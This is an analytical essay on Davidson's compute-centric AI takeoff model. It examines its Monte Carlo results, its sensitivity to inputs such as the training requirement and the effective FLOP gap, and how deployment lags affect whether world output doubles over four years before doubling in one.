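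Together these rates make effective compute grow about fivefold a year at first, then about two and a half times a year once the largest training run can't take a bigger share of the world's chips. In a rough calculation without any help from AI, Davidson found that effective compute would take eight years to grow ten-thousandfold, the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them. In the full model, bottlenecks lengthen this to about twelve years, and AI's help then shortens it to about five. The automation equations therefore cut the time by more than half, although there is much less evidence for them than for the past growth of chips and training runs.

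The wake-up raises operations per dollar only slowly, because progress depends on cumulative research spending. If annual spending switches from 5% growth to 17%, cumulative spending takes about eight years to reach 10% annual growth. Davidson worried that this made the model too cautious, since companies might more than double their spending at once.

He set these growth rates directly instead of deriving them from investors' expected returns. In the model, whether a training run would pay for itself therefore doesn't affect whether anyone undertakes it, and the investment surge starts at the same level of automation however long AI took to get there. *GATE* (2025), a later model of AI automation, also uses semi-endogenous research but includes adjustment costs that make it expensive to expand computing power and other capital suddenly.

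### Assumptions that shape the sequence of doublings

Four of Davidson's assumptions affect the order in which output doubles. One is that AI's abilities improve smoothly with effective compute. A simulated path must therefore pass through every share of automated tasks between 20% and 100%, though it can do so very quickly, as Davidson argued in reply to Christiano. In the simpler version of the equations, AI's contribution to growth is half the share of automated tasks multiplied by the growth rate of effective compute. If effective compute grows at 100% a year, automating 10% of tasks adds 5 percentage points to growth, and automating 80% adds 40 points. A world that went from 10% to 80% in a year would have little time for a four-year doubling. Davidson gave a probability of about 6% to a real jump, which he defined as more than ten years of progress at the earlier pace happening all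 at once.

Davidson also uses a fixed list of tasks. But automation creates new kinds of work, and AI that can do every task of 2020 might be unable to do some of the new ones. He argues that human tasks already become more valuable in the model as AI makes everything else plentiful, and that this can stand in for new work. Someone who expects many new human tasks can choose a lower ρ and a higher training requirement. This is reasonable for gradual change, though he conceded that a fixed list might mislead in other ways.

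A related objection is that machines have already automated most of what people did before the industrial revolution without causing an explosion in growth. Davidson replies that growth depends on how quickly automation happens. Automating 90% of tasks multiplies output by at least ten. A tenfold increase over 300 years is growth of less than 1% a year, but over ten years it is about 26% a year, enough for output to double within four years.

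The model does not include robots. Davidson divides all work between capital and cognitive labour, and leaves out tasks that need human hands. This probably exaggerates early growth, because even if AI could do all the thinking in a building firm, people would still have to lay the bricks. He suggested that the omission might make the gain from automating 20% of tasks look up to twice as large as it is, but he thought the calculation also left out benefits of about the same size from AI doing its tasks better and in greater quantity.

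Later on, the lack of robots has the opposite effect. Once cognitive work is plentiful, capital limits output, and in the model capital takes many decades to start doubling every year. Davidson expected billions of AI systems to design self-replicating factories much sooner. *The AI industrial explosion part 2 transition dynamics* starts from the same possibility, with investors building factories where robots make more robots and factories. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, a one-year doubling near full automation may come from a sudden abundance of cognitive work, after which growth slows again.

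General productivity, A in the output equation, grows at a rate that Davidson set in advance. Together with population growth, it gives about 3% growth a year without AI. In the model, AI speeds up research on chips and algorithms, but not research in medicine, materials or energy. Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a growth model in which automation extends to the production of ideas as well as goods. Davidson agreed that adding this to his model would make takeoff faster, though perhaps not by much at first. Doubling the inputs to production doubles output immediately, whereas doubling research speeds up progress, and the gains take years to accumulate.

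### Doubling times before full automation

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, summarise the simulated paths with the median doubling times of three quantities at four dates, looking back from the year in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks. The growth rates in the last column follow from the doubling times of world output.

| Years before full automation | Operations per dollar: years to double | Efficiency of algorithms: years to double | World output: years to double | World output: growth per year |
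|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 169% |

Ten years before full automation, the world economy grows much as it does now. Five years before, it grows about as fast as the fastest-growing countries have. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years, when chips and algorithms also begin to improve several times faster. Davidson notes that the growth rates for output are probably too high because the model leaves out deployment delays.

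The medians also give a rough idea of whether such a path passes the four-before-one test. If we treat them as the growth rates at each date and join them with a smooth curve, the first one-year doubling begins a little less than two years before full automation. In the four years before that doubling begins, output grows by roughly 85% to 90%, depending on how we draw the curve. The test requires output to double in those four years, so the path narrowly fails.

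This is consistent with the finding that 74% of paths passed in one set of simulations, because Davidson took the median separately at each date, so no single simulation has to follow the curve, and the spread around it is wide. But the near miss suggests that many simulated paths run close to the boundary, where a slightly longer transition would turn a fail into a pass. Davidson's best guess in the *Takeoff speeds report* was similarly intermediate, with a couple of doublings during the transition each taking only a third or a quarter as long as the one before.

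## From AI timelines to a probability: the Monte Carlo results

The path through the model's median doubling times narrowly fails the four-before-one test, so the share of simulated paths that pass depends on how widely the inputs vary around their central values and which values tend to occur together. Epoch AI ran the model on 10,000 sets of inputs, then on another set of draws in which advanced AI takes less computing power to train.

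### How the program draws its inputs

For most inputs, Davidson chose a best guess, a "conservative" value that makes takeoff slower, and an "aggressive" value that makes it faster. The program picks a value between the conservative value and the best guess half the time, and between the best guess and the aggressive value the other half. Within each range it samples uniformly on a log scale, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4.

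Software returns, for example, are the number of times algorithms double in efficiency when cumulative research doubles. Davidson's best guess is 1.25, with a range of 0.8 to 5. Under this rule, a quarter of the values drawn are below 1, the level at which software progress stops accelerating by itself on a fixed stock of chips. Another quarter are above 2.5.

The program instead draws the training requirement from the wide distribution that Cotra built from comparisons with brains and evolution. Davidson multiplied this distribution by ten and lowered the probability that training would take more computing than evolution did, from 10% to 4%.

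Drawing each input independently would often produce implausible combinations, such as investment surging in chip research while software research stagnates. Davidson therefore correlated some of the inputs. He strongly correlated investment growth across different areas of AI. He also used a medium correlation between the training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, so AI that is harder to build tends to have a wider gap between performing 20% of tasks and performing 100%. Another medium correlation makes investment grow faster when the training requirement is low, because spending then starts from a smaller base.

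Correlations leave the range of each input unchanged but make extreme combinations more common. Two independent inputs both land in their fastest tenth in 1% of draws, compared with 10% if they are perfectly correlated. Davidson thinks he set the correlations too high, which would exaggerate the number of very fast and very slow paths. He also notes that his outer values are hard limits, which has the opposite effect.

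Epoch AI's instructions for the code instead describe the outer values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution. Each input would then fall outside Davidson's range in a tenth of draws, and with thirty independent inputs, 96% of draws would contain at least one such value. The extra spread would probably pull a result like 74% closer to 50%. Davidson's description is more likely to be right for the published runs, because it is more detailed and refers to those runs.

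The program rejects any draw that implies AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of AI research, since that contradicts the present. It then keeps the training requirement and redraws everything else, because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for the fact that nobody seemed close to training transformative AI. These rejections narrow the median effective FLOP gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. This is one reason the median simulated takeoff lasts about three years, while a single run with all the best guesses lasts five.

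### The results of the two runs

The two columns below differ only in the distribution of the training requirement, measured in operations at the efficiency of 2020 algorithms.

| | Median requirement 10³⁶ | Median requirement 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that pass four-before-one | 74% | 49% |
| Paths that pass eight-before-two | 47% | 32% |
| Full automation, median year | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 10th to 90th percentile | 2029 to 2100 or later | 2027 to 2054 |
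| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks, median | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Years from 20% to 100% of tasks, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 | 0.5 to 6.1 |

With 10,000 draws, chance alone would move these percentages by about one point, so the drop from 74% to 49% comes from the change in the training requirement. The drop is large even though the median length of takeoff shortens by only 1.2 years, so many paths must lie close to the boundary of the test.

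Christiano predicted that the world would pass both tests, but even in the 10³⁶ run, at most 47% of paths do so. At least 27% pass four-before-one but fail eight-before-two. In these paths, output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, but growth rises through moderate rates too quickly for output to double over eight years before it doubles in two.

Someone who finds the two distributions equally believable can average their results and get about 62%. Averaging is valid because it amounts to pooling the two sets of draws. A probability for a particular arrival date is harder to get because each run mixes early and late arrivals. In the 10³⁶ run, a tenth of the paths reach full automation before 2030 and others take until the end of the century, and the 74% covers them all.

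The simulations also record how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. In the 10³⁶ run the median is 2.4 years, and the middle 80% of values run from 0.7 to 12.2 years. These durations give a rough idea of how quickly growth can accelerate on a path that still passes. If the growth rate climbs in a straight line, the borderline path takes about six months to go from 5% to 20%. Suppose instead that the growth rate rises by a constant percentage, so that at time t it is G × e^(k(t − t1)), where t1 is again the start of the first one-year doubling. The logarithm of output then rises by G(e^k − 1)/k in the year after t1 and by G(1 − e^(−4k))/k in the four years before. The path passes if the second amount is at least as large as the first, which means

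e^k + e^(−4k) ≤ 2

This holds for k up to about 0.656. On the borderline path, the growth rate doubles roughly every 13 months and takes two years to rise from 5% to 20%.

The simulated paths seem to fall between these two cases. If the 26% of paths that do not pass were also the 26% that climb fastest from 5% to 20% growth, the dividing line would be a climb of about 1.2 years. The two groups won't match exactly, but on a typical path near the boundary, people probably have about a year between 5% growth, which is high, and 20% growth, which is far beyond anything the world economy has seen.

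### Why AI that is easier to build gives faster sequences

A low training requirement limits how wide the effective FLOP gap can be. By 2022, developers had used about 10²⁴ operations in a single training run, and AI could still do less than 1% of the economy's tasks. The progress from 1% to 100% of tasks therefore has to fit between 10²⁴ operations and the training requirement. Under Davidson's rule for spacing out the tasks, that progress spans one and a half times as many powers of ten as the gap, which runs from 20% to 100%. If the requirement is 10³⁶, twelve powers of ten are available, so the gap can be as wide as eight, the top of his range. If the requirement is 10³¹, only seven are available, and the gap can't exceed about four and a half. The program rejects wider gaps, and its limit on research tasks can rule out some narrower ones too.

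Developers can also cross the gap faster if AI is easier to build. They can quickly enlarge a training run by giving it a greater share of the world's AI chips, which requires no new factories. Davidson estimated that this share had room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 when he wrote, but would have room to grow by a factor of only 10 to 100 by 2030. If AI starts doing a fifth of all tasks while the share is still small, a developer might cross a narrow gap almost entirely by moving chips into one run. If that level of AI comes much later, the largest run may already use as many chips as it can get. Further growth then depends on better chips, better algorithms and more chip production.

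The third reason is the correlation that makes investment grow faster when the training requirement is low. Davidson had an argument for this correlation, but he set it as an input, so the simulation is not independent evidence for it.

A low requirement also has an opposing effect, because the world has less hardware when it first trains AI that can do everything and so can run fewer copies of it. Davidson thought that below about 10²⁸ operations there might be too few copies to speed up research much. At 10³¹ this effect is evidently too weak to offset the others.

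Full automation can arrive earlier with either a faster or a slower takeoff. If the training requirement stays fixed, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because AI starts to help with research and raise output at a lower level of effective compute. It also slows takeoff, because effective compute has further to grow after AI can perform 20% of tasks. A forecaster might therefore move full automation from 2043 to 2035 because the last tasks now seem easier than expected, in which case the probability of a four-year doubling coming first should fall. If the reason is instead that weaker AI has turned out to be unexpectedly useful, that probability should rise.

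The two published runs vary only the training requirement, so they show only the effect of the first reason, that AI is easy to build. Anyone who reads the 49% as the answer for short timelines is assuming that timelines are short for that reason.

### Paths without full automation, and results that differ between versions

In the 10³⁶ run, 11% of paths do not reach full automation by 2100. Davidson excludes them when he reports the length of takeoff, but he does not say whether he also excludes them when calculating the 74%. Some of these paths could contain a four-year doubling but no one-year doubling, and others could contain neither.

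How much the unfinished paths matter depends on what the 74% covers. If it covers all 10,000 draws, then between 71% and 83% of the paths with full automation pass. The lower figure assumes that all the unfinished paths pass, and the higher figure assumes that none do. If the 74% covers only paths with full automation, then between 66% and 77% of all draws pass. The uncertainty is smaller in the 10³¹ run, where fewer than 10% of paths are unfinished.

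The same doubt applies to paths that reach full automation but in which output never doubles within a year. If the program counts every such path with a four-year doubling as a pass, the 74% is not the probability that a four-year doubling comes first, given that a one-year doubling happens.

The published medians also differ. Davidson gives 2043 for full automation and 2.9 years for takeoff, while the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives 2045 and 3.6 years for what seems to be the same analysis. Neither explains the difference. The most likely cause is that they report different versions of the model or its inputs. Another sign of revision is that Davidson's main text puts the "wake-up", when investment in AI surges, at 6% of tasks, but a footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy puts it at 3%. In a version with a longer takeoff, the share of passing paths would probably be somewhat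 higher than 74%.

The date 2040, which later writers often give as the model's prediction, probably comes from a single run that used the best guess for every input. Davidson's best-guess scenario reached full automation in 2044, or about five years earlier when he allowed developers to make up for a smaller training run by letting the AI think for longer.

Davidson adjusted the length of takeoff for what the model omits, but did not adjust the 74%. He added about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, and otherwise made takeoff about 30% longer. Applied to world output, the first change would lower the share of paths that pass and the second would raise it. So many paths lie near the boundary that the net effect is hard to guess.

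### What newer evidence does to the inputs

The model's inputs describe AI as of about 2022. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), computing power and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

An update from early 2025 shows how this happens. The forecaster changed two inputs, one of which was the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs. The original model had assumed growth of about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's newer measurements showed the computing power in these runs growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient, which together make about twelvefold growth. This change alone moved the projected date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

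The forecaster also lowered the training requirement. They judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that developers had used the equivalent of about 10²⁷ operations to train them. In the original model, going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. Applying the same scaling from 2.5% gives a training requirement of about 2 × 10³² operations, several thousand times lower than Davidson's best guess. With both changes, full automation arrives in late 2028.

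Unlike Cotra's comparisons with biology, this evidence is based on what AI systems can do now. But it depends on the assumed width of the remaining gap and on a guess of 2.5% for the share of tasks automated, which the forecaster thought could be anywhere from 1% to 10%. In the most conservative scenario, with 1% of tasks automated and a wider gap, the requirement is 10³⁵.

No one seems to have published a rerun of the four-before-one test with these inputs, but a rough calculation is possible. The share of paths that pass rises by 25 percentage points as the median requirement increases from 10³¹ to 10³⁶, or five points for each factor of ten. This gives a four-before-one probability of about 55% at 2 × 10³², and it would be 69% at 10³⁵. The same method gives about 36% for eight-before-two at 2 × 10³².

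These interpolated figures are probably too high because they leave out the faster growth in effective compute. At twelvefold growth a year, developers cross a ten-thousandfold gap in 3.7 years without any help from AI, compared with about eight years in Davidson's estimate. In the updated single run, the time from 20% to 100% of tasks falls by roughly half, from about five years to between two and three. The median fell by only about 40% between the run that gave 74% and the run that gave 49%. A full rerun could therefore easily come out below 49%, though the update also keeps the gap wide while lowering the requirement, which would offset some of the effect.

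Accounting for the passage of time would instead raise the probability, but only slightly. In a tenth of the paths in the 10³¹ run, AI could do every cognitive task by the start of 2027. Nearly all of those paths have now proved wrong, and they were probably among the fastest. Even if all of them failed the test, removing them would raise the probability only from 49% to 54%.

The forecaster supported the guess of 2.5% with evidence from 2024. That November, METR published RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. The best models it tested scored about as well as human researchers when both had roughly four hours, but people improved much more than the models with more time. Epoch AI had also interviewed AI researchers, who disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work but agreed that most of the automation in the short term would be in software engineering.

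The two sources suggest that the share of research that AI can automate, in Davidson's sense, was no longer negligible in 2024. Neither measures that share, so they cannot show whether it was 1% or 10%. The updated central scenario starts from 2.5% and has AI able to do at least 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027.

AI research may also get well ahead of the rest of the economy. In December 2025, one of the forecasters behind the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gave a 60% chance that AI would take less than three years to go from fully automating a leading developer's coding to far surpassing the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and a 30% chance that it would take less than one year. World output could hardly complete a slow doubling in that time unless it had already started to accelerate.

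If the first one-year doubling of world output began at the start of 2029, soon after the updated model's date for full automation, output could pass the test only by doubling over the four years from the start of 2025, or over some earlier four-year period. Growth in 2025 and 2026 has been only about 3% a year, so output would have to grow by about 37% a year in both 2027 and 2028. With full automation that early, the world could realistically pass only if the one-year doubling came some years after AI became capable of producing it.

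## Which assumptions move the probability most

The runs that gave 74% and 49% differ only in how much computing power it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task. To see how much the other inputs matter, Davidson moved each from its conservative value to its aggressive value while holding the rest fixed. He then ranked them by their effect on the length of takeoff, the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks.

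| Rank | Assumption | Best guess | Change that shortens takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | 10³⁶ operations | Lower |
| 2 | Effective FLOP gap | 10,000 (range 10 to 100 million) | Narrower |
| 3 | Effort wasted when more researchers work in parallel | Twice the researchers make about 1.6 times the progress | Less waste |
| 4 | Returns to software research | 1.25 (range 0.8 to 5) | Higher |
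| 5 | Ease of automating AI research compared with other work | Somewhat easier | Much easier |
| 6 | How far the tasks AI can't do hold back research | ρ = −0.5 | Less |
| 7 | How far longer thinking can replace a larger training run | Training run perhaps 10 to 1,000 times smaller | Further |

The ranking has two weaknesses as a guide to the four-before-one test. It is about the length of takeoff rather than world output, which the test uses. It also shows each input's effect only when all the others are at their default values. An unnamed reviewer points out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that this is misleading if one input's effect depends on another input. The reviewer would prefer to average each input's effect over many values of the others, and to test inputs in pairs.

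An input that barely matters at the best guesses can decide the result when the effective FLOP gap is narrow. One example is how fast the largest training run's share of the world's chips grows. Suppose this share can grow a hundredfold in total, and everything else makes effective compute grow 2.5-fold a year. Davidson's central guess is that the share grows tenfold in about three years, but he finds a hundredfold increase in one year conceivable. If the gap is 10,000, that faster growth cuts the time to cross it only from 5.5 years to 5. If the gap is 100, it cuts the time from 2.7 years to 0.8.

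The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a scenario in which one developer buys most of a year's output from a leading chip company and trains a system with a hundred times as much computing power as any before it. Developers who enlarge their training runs earlier leave less room for such a leap. Early investment can therefore slow takeoff, although it may also bring powerful AI sooner.

### Takeoff length and the four-before-one test

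The two Monte Carlo runs give a rough idea of how long a takeoff must be to pass. If the shortest takeoffs were exactly the ones that failed, the dividing line would be about 1.5 years in the run that gave 74% and 1.7 years in the run that gave 49%. The real boundary is blurred, because two takeoffs of equal length can affect output differently. A five-year takeoff probably passes and a six-month one probably fails, but between one and three years, length alone is a poor predictor.

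Davidson also ran several scenarios with and without AI speeding up its own development. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives these lengths, in years:

| Scenario | With AI's help | Without AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Medium timelines, aggressive inputs | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
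| Medium timelines, conservative inputs | 27.0 | 46.5 |

AI's help makes takeoff between 1.7 and 4.5 times as fast, and Davidson's overall figure is about 2.5. But it doesn't move takeoff across the rough dividing line in any of these scenarios. The aggressive takeoff would probably fail the test even without AI's help, because it would still last only 0.9 years. The best-guess and conservative takeoffs would probably pass either way. At a speed-up of 2.5, AI's help changes the likely result only for takeoffs that would otherwise last about two to four years.

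In the aggressive scenario, takeoff is fast mainly because developers have little further to go and can enlarge their training runs quickly. AI that improves itself, which people often cite as the cause of a fast takeoff, contributes less.

Surprisingly, takeoff without AI's help is slower with short timelines than with medium ones, probably because easily trained AI arrives while the world still has too few chips to replace every worker. Replacing AI researchers takes far fewer copies of the AI. For research tasks alone, takeoff without AI's help is faster with short timelines, lasting 8.8 years compared with 12.5 in the medium case.

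### How wide is the effective FLOP gap?

When Davidson wrote the *Takeoff speeds report*, no AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, so he could not measure how much more computing power it would take to go from 20% to 100%. The report instead collects indirect comparisons.

Some estimates compare different tasks. An extrapolation of language models' test scores suggested that the last test would take roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much training as the first. Davidson lowered this to 1,000 because developers had since found more efficient ways to enlarge models, then raised it to 100,000 because paid work varies more than language tests do. He also noted that AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, took roughly 10,000 times as much computing power to train as the early language model GPT-1, although the two are about the same size.

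Other comparisons stay within one ability. In the board game Go, an AI system needs perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as much training to go from intermediate amateur to the best in the world. For general intelligence, Davidson guessed from studies of human brain size that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times as large takes 24 such increases, which would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. If training a model ten times as large takes a hundred times as much computing power, the gap between those two levels is only a factor of 100 in training compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the range of real human brain sizes.

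He also considered how long the tasks last. If AI can learn the easier jobs from tasks that take ten seconds but must learn the hardest from tasks that take a month, the gap could exceed 100,000.

Awkward workflows could instead make the gap very narrow, even if AI's abilities improve gradually. Suppose all work consists of 100 basic tasks, every job needs 90 of them, and a firm can't use AI in a job until the AI can do 80 of those 90. AI would be almost useless until it had mastered most of the basic tasks, and then firms could automate nearly every job at about the same time.

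Davidson weighed these comparisons and settled on a gap of 10,000. The reviewer objects that several of them give only a minimum. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do mentally, so AI may start doing paid work long before it resembles a capable person. In that case, the range of human ability understates the gap. The estimate should be at least as large as the largest minimum, so averaging the minimums makes it too low.

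This criticism seems right, and it supports a gap of 100,000 or more, which would make passing the test more likely. The argument about workflows still counts against a gap that large, and a low training requirement limits the gap in any case. If AI that can do everything takes only 10³⁰ operations to train, Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to between 100 and 1,000. The reviewer also didn't expect a slow takeoff overall. They thought some new technique might carry AI "over the finish line" within a few years, in a way the model can't represent.

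A rough calculation puts the gap that separates passing the test from failing it in the lower part of Davidson's range. Suppose the share of chips in the largest run can grow tenfold, at his central rate, and AI's help makes the crossing 2.5 times as fast. A gap of 100 then takes about 1.1 years to cross and a gap of 1,000 takes about 2 years, on either side of the dividing line of roughly a year and a half. Whether the gap is 10,000 or 100 million matters much less, because takeoff would probably be slow enough to pass the test either way.

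Letting AI think for longer could reduce the additional training it needs to go from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. Davidson cites a case in which a model generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and then chose the best. This improved its results as much as making the model 30 times as large. Such methods would reduce the additional training needed if they help more with the hardest tasks than with the easier ones.

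### Returns to research

Returns to chip research are far higher than returns to software research, but because of how spending grows, they aren't among the seven most important inputs. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives past returns of 4.3 to 7.1, depending on the period. If cumulative spending grows at its recent rate of 5.4% a year, operations per dollar grow 23% a year with the lower return and 38% with the higher one.

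Software research is different because spending on it grows at about 25% a year. With a return of 0.8, algorithms improve at 20% a year, and with a return of 5, they improve at 125%. The difference is 105 percentage points, in a model where effective compute initially grows at a continuous rate of about 156% a year.

Davidson's estimate of software returns depends on how fast research had been growing. He started from a count of people who published papers, adjusted for salaries, which implied growth of 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs (networks of connected data). He used the 20% because his measure of progress also came from computer vision. Using 36% instead would lower the estimated return from 1.25 to about 0.7, which is too low for a software singularity. But Davidson suspected that all three growth figures were too high, and correcting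 for that would raise the return.

Epoch AI's later finding that algorithms become three times as efficient each year also suggests a higher return. With a return of 1.25, cumulative research would have to grow 2.4-fold every year to produce that pace. If research grew at 42% a year, the fastest of the three earlier rates, the return would be about 2.6. That estimate is uncertain because investment in AI has risen so much since 2022 that research may have grown faster than 42% a year. Davidson calculates that with a return of 2.5, full automation comes about three years sooner and takeoff is faster, which makes a path more likely to fail the test.

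The reviewer gives another reason to expect faster software progress. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, improve on an older design by a larger factor as training runs grow. Measurements on runs of 10²⁴ operations would underestimate their advantage at 10³⁶ by a factor of about 150. With three more such advances, the error could reach a factor of several million. This estimate extrapolates a long way from one comparison between two designs. If it is right, algorithms would improve fastest when training runs are largest.

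### Does duplicated effort slow takeoff?

Researchers who work at the same time often repeat each other's work. The model represents this by raising the amount of research to a power, λ, of about 0.7. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies useful research by 2^0.7, or about 1.6.

One critic of the model thought a λ of 0.7 was far too generous, citing estimates of 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning. At λ = 0.1, twice as many researchers would achieve only 7% more. The critic argued that rival companies and countries pursue the same innovations separately, and that hype attracts investors who can't recognise a bad project. With the other inputs at their best guesses, changing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter who tried the aggressive settings found a delay of only two years, and added that wasteful competition is common in other industries too.

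The *Takeoff speeds report* contains a stronger answer. Past data tell us how fast research grew and how fast technology improved. If research grows steadily, the ratio of the two rates equals λ × r, where r is the return to research:

growth of technology / growth of research = λ × r

Someone who lowers λ must therefore raise r by the same factor, or the model no longer fits the past. If λ is 0.1 and r stays at 1.25, research growing at 20% a year improves algorithms by only 2.5% a year. Even Davidson's cautious estimate of past progress is ten times that. Raising r to match leaves the forecast for steady growth unchanged.

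Duplication still has some effect when research spending suddenly accelerates, because it makes technology slower to respond. This slows takeoff and makes passing the test slightly more likely. But Davidson changed the penalty for duplication while holding returns fixed, so ranking duplication third probably overstates its importance.

Severe duplication would also make fast AI researchers more valuable. A thousand people working in parallel produce 1,000^λ units of useful research, while one researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast produces 1,000. The fast researcher therefore produces 1,000^(1−λ) times as much, which is about 8 times at λ = 0.7 and about 500 times at λ = 0.1. The commenter also noted that if AI does half of a researcher's work, the researcher finishes projects twice as fast without anyone new joining the field and duplicating others' work.

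### Which tasks AI automates first

The median takeoff in Davidson's simulations fell from about four years to three when he allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work. This possibility also makes it less likely that output doubles slowly before it doubles fast, because much of the acceleration in AI then happens before output has grown substantially.

The reviewer saw arguments on both sides. AI research requires deep understanding and creativity, but much of it is programming, and a computer can often check whether a program works, which gives developers an almost unlimited supply of training material. AI companies also have the strongest incentive to reorganise their own work around AI.

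The effect of ρ, which represents substitution between tasks, is harder to judge from the length of takeoff. If ρ is lower, the tasks that only people can do hold back AI research more, so takeoff lasts longer. But they also hold back output more until AI can do them, so more of the growth comes at the end. Davidson considers the evidence for his best guess for ρ only weakly relevant.

The model's production equations make the second effect visible. Suppose that physical capital stays fixed and there is enough AI to do a thousand times the work of all human workers. World output, as a multiple of its starting level, would then be:

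| ρ | Half of tasks automated | All tasks automated | Increase from the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2.6 | 3.8 | ×1.5 |
| −0.5 | 2.1 | 3.8 | ×1.8 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 3.8 | ×2.1 |

If AI took over the second half of tasks within a year, output would double in that year only in the last row, where tasks substitute for one another least. A ranking by takeoff length reflects the delay to AI research but not this effect on output. In the part of the model that covers goods and services, ρ affects AI progress only indirectly, mainly through spending on chips. ρ could therefore matter a good deal for the four-before-one test without appearing among the seven inputs.

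### Spending after the wake-up

The ranking also omits every growth rate for investment, although the *Takeoff speeds report* gives wide ranges around the central rates: 10% to 40% a year for chip production, 15% to 40% for software research and 8% to 35% for chip research.

Davidson based the range for chip research on earlier surges in research spending. American spending on defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and spending on space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. More recently, research spending grew 19% a year at the chip designer Nvidia and 17% at ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing machines. He also noted how quickly scientists changed subject in early 2020, when the number of covid-19 papers rose almost a hundredfold in six months, but he doubted that the newcomers were as productive as established experts.

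Varying these rates one at a time makes them look less important than they are. Suppose developers still have to increase effective compute a thousandfold and can no longer give the largest training run a bigger share of the world's chips. At the central rates, and without AI's help, this takes about 8.5 years. Varying either chip production or software spending across its range gives about 7 to 10 years, while varying both together gives about 6 to 12.

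The wider range is more realistic, because a government or company that rushes to build chip factories will probably also hire more software researchers. The Monte Carlo runs account for this by using correlated draws, so the 74% and 49% include the combined effect of these rates, but Davidson's ranking of individual inputs does not.

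## Deployment lags before full automation

The inputs in Davidson's ranking determine how quickly AI improves and what it could add to output, but not how long employers take to start using it. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI takes over a task as soon as it can "readily" do it. "Readily" allows for up to a year of adjustment, but the program does not add that year, or any further delay, to the path of output.

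Davidson describes two opposing effects of this omission. With lags, early AI systems would contribute less to building their successors, so AI would improve more slowly. He does not expect this effect to be large, because AI research and chip production don't deal directly with the public and so face fewer regulations and less resistance from customers who distrust AI. But businesses probably also take longer to adopt weaker AI than stronger AI, so the economic effects of successive systems would arrive closer together.

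Which effect is larger depends on how we measure takeoff. In a footnote in Open Philanthropy's copy, Davidson expects lags to slow takeoff if it is measured between two levels of AI ability. If it is measured between two rates of economic growth, such as 5% and 20% a year, he thinks the bunching might more than offset the delay. The four-before-one test uses only economic growth, so by his reasoning lags could lower the 74%.

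His adjusted personal estimates concern AI's abilities, so they don't resolve this. He lengthened his takeoff estimate partly because AI companies would need time to put AI to work in their own research and displaced workers would need time to move to other tasks. He left out the possibility that people would hold AI back for more than six months for fear of a catastrophe.

### Equal, shrinking and growing lags

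Suppose AI's abilities take C years to go from having a minor effect to full automation. If the first systems wait L₁ years before businesses use them and the last wait L₂ years, the economic climb lasts

C + L₂ − L₁

The length of the climb depends only on the difference between the two lags. If every system waits the same time, whether three years or twenty, the whole path happens that much later and the result of the test is unchanged.

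A shrinking deployment lag can change the result. Suppose AI's abilities take four years to go from minor to full, and businesses use every system immediately. Suppose also that growth rises in a straight line from 3% to 100% a year over that time and then stays there. Output more than quadruples before the first one-year doubling begins, so the path easily passes the test.

Now suppose the earliest systems are deployed after a three-year delay and the final ones immediately. Growth stays at 3% until the end of the third year, and the whole climb happens in the fourth. Output rises by 9% over the first three years and by 44% in the next, or 57% in total. The path fails because the first one-year doubling begins at that point, before output has doubled. Growth climbed for only one year, and a straight-line climb has to last about two years to pass.

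This example may understate the squeeze, because it assumes that the AI in use determines the growth rate. If each system instead adds a fixed amount to output when businesses adopt it, a fourfold gain that would have taken four years happens in one.

If the deployment lag shrinks by more than a year each year, later systems reach the economy before earlier ones. For example, a system that appears in 2030 with a four-year lag reaches the economy in 2034. A system that appears in 2032 with a one-year lag arrives in 2033, so businesses never adopt the older one.

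The climb takes longer if the deployment lag grows along the way. If the lag in the example is one year for the first systems and five years for the last, the climb takes eight years, and output grows about eightfold in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

Davidson's published results allow a rough estimate of this effect. In the run that gave 74%, takeoffs passed if they lasted longer than roughly 1.5 years. If the lag shrinks by a year during takeoff, AI's abilities must climb for about 2.5 years for the economic climb to last 1.5. About 45% of the takeoffs in that run are shorter than 2.5 years, so the share that pass falls to about 55%. The same method gives the other figures below.

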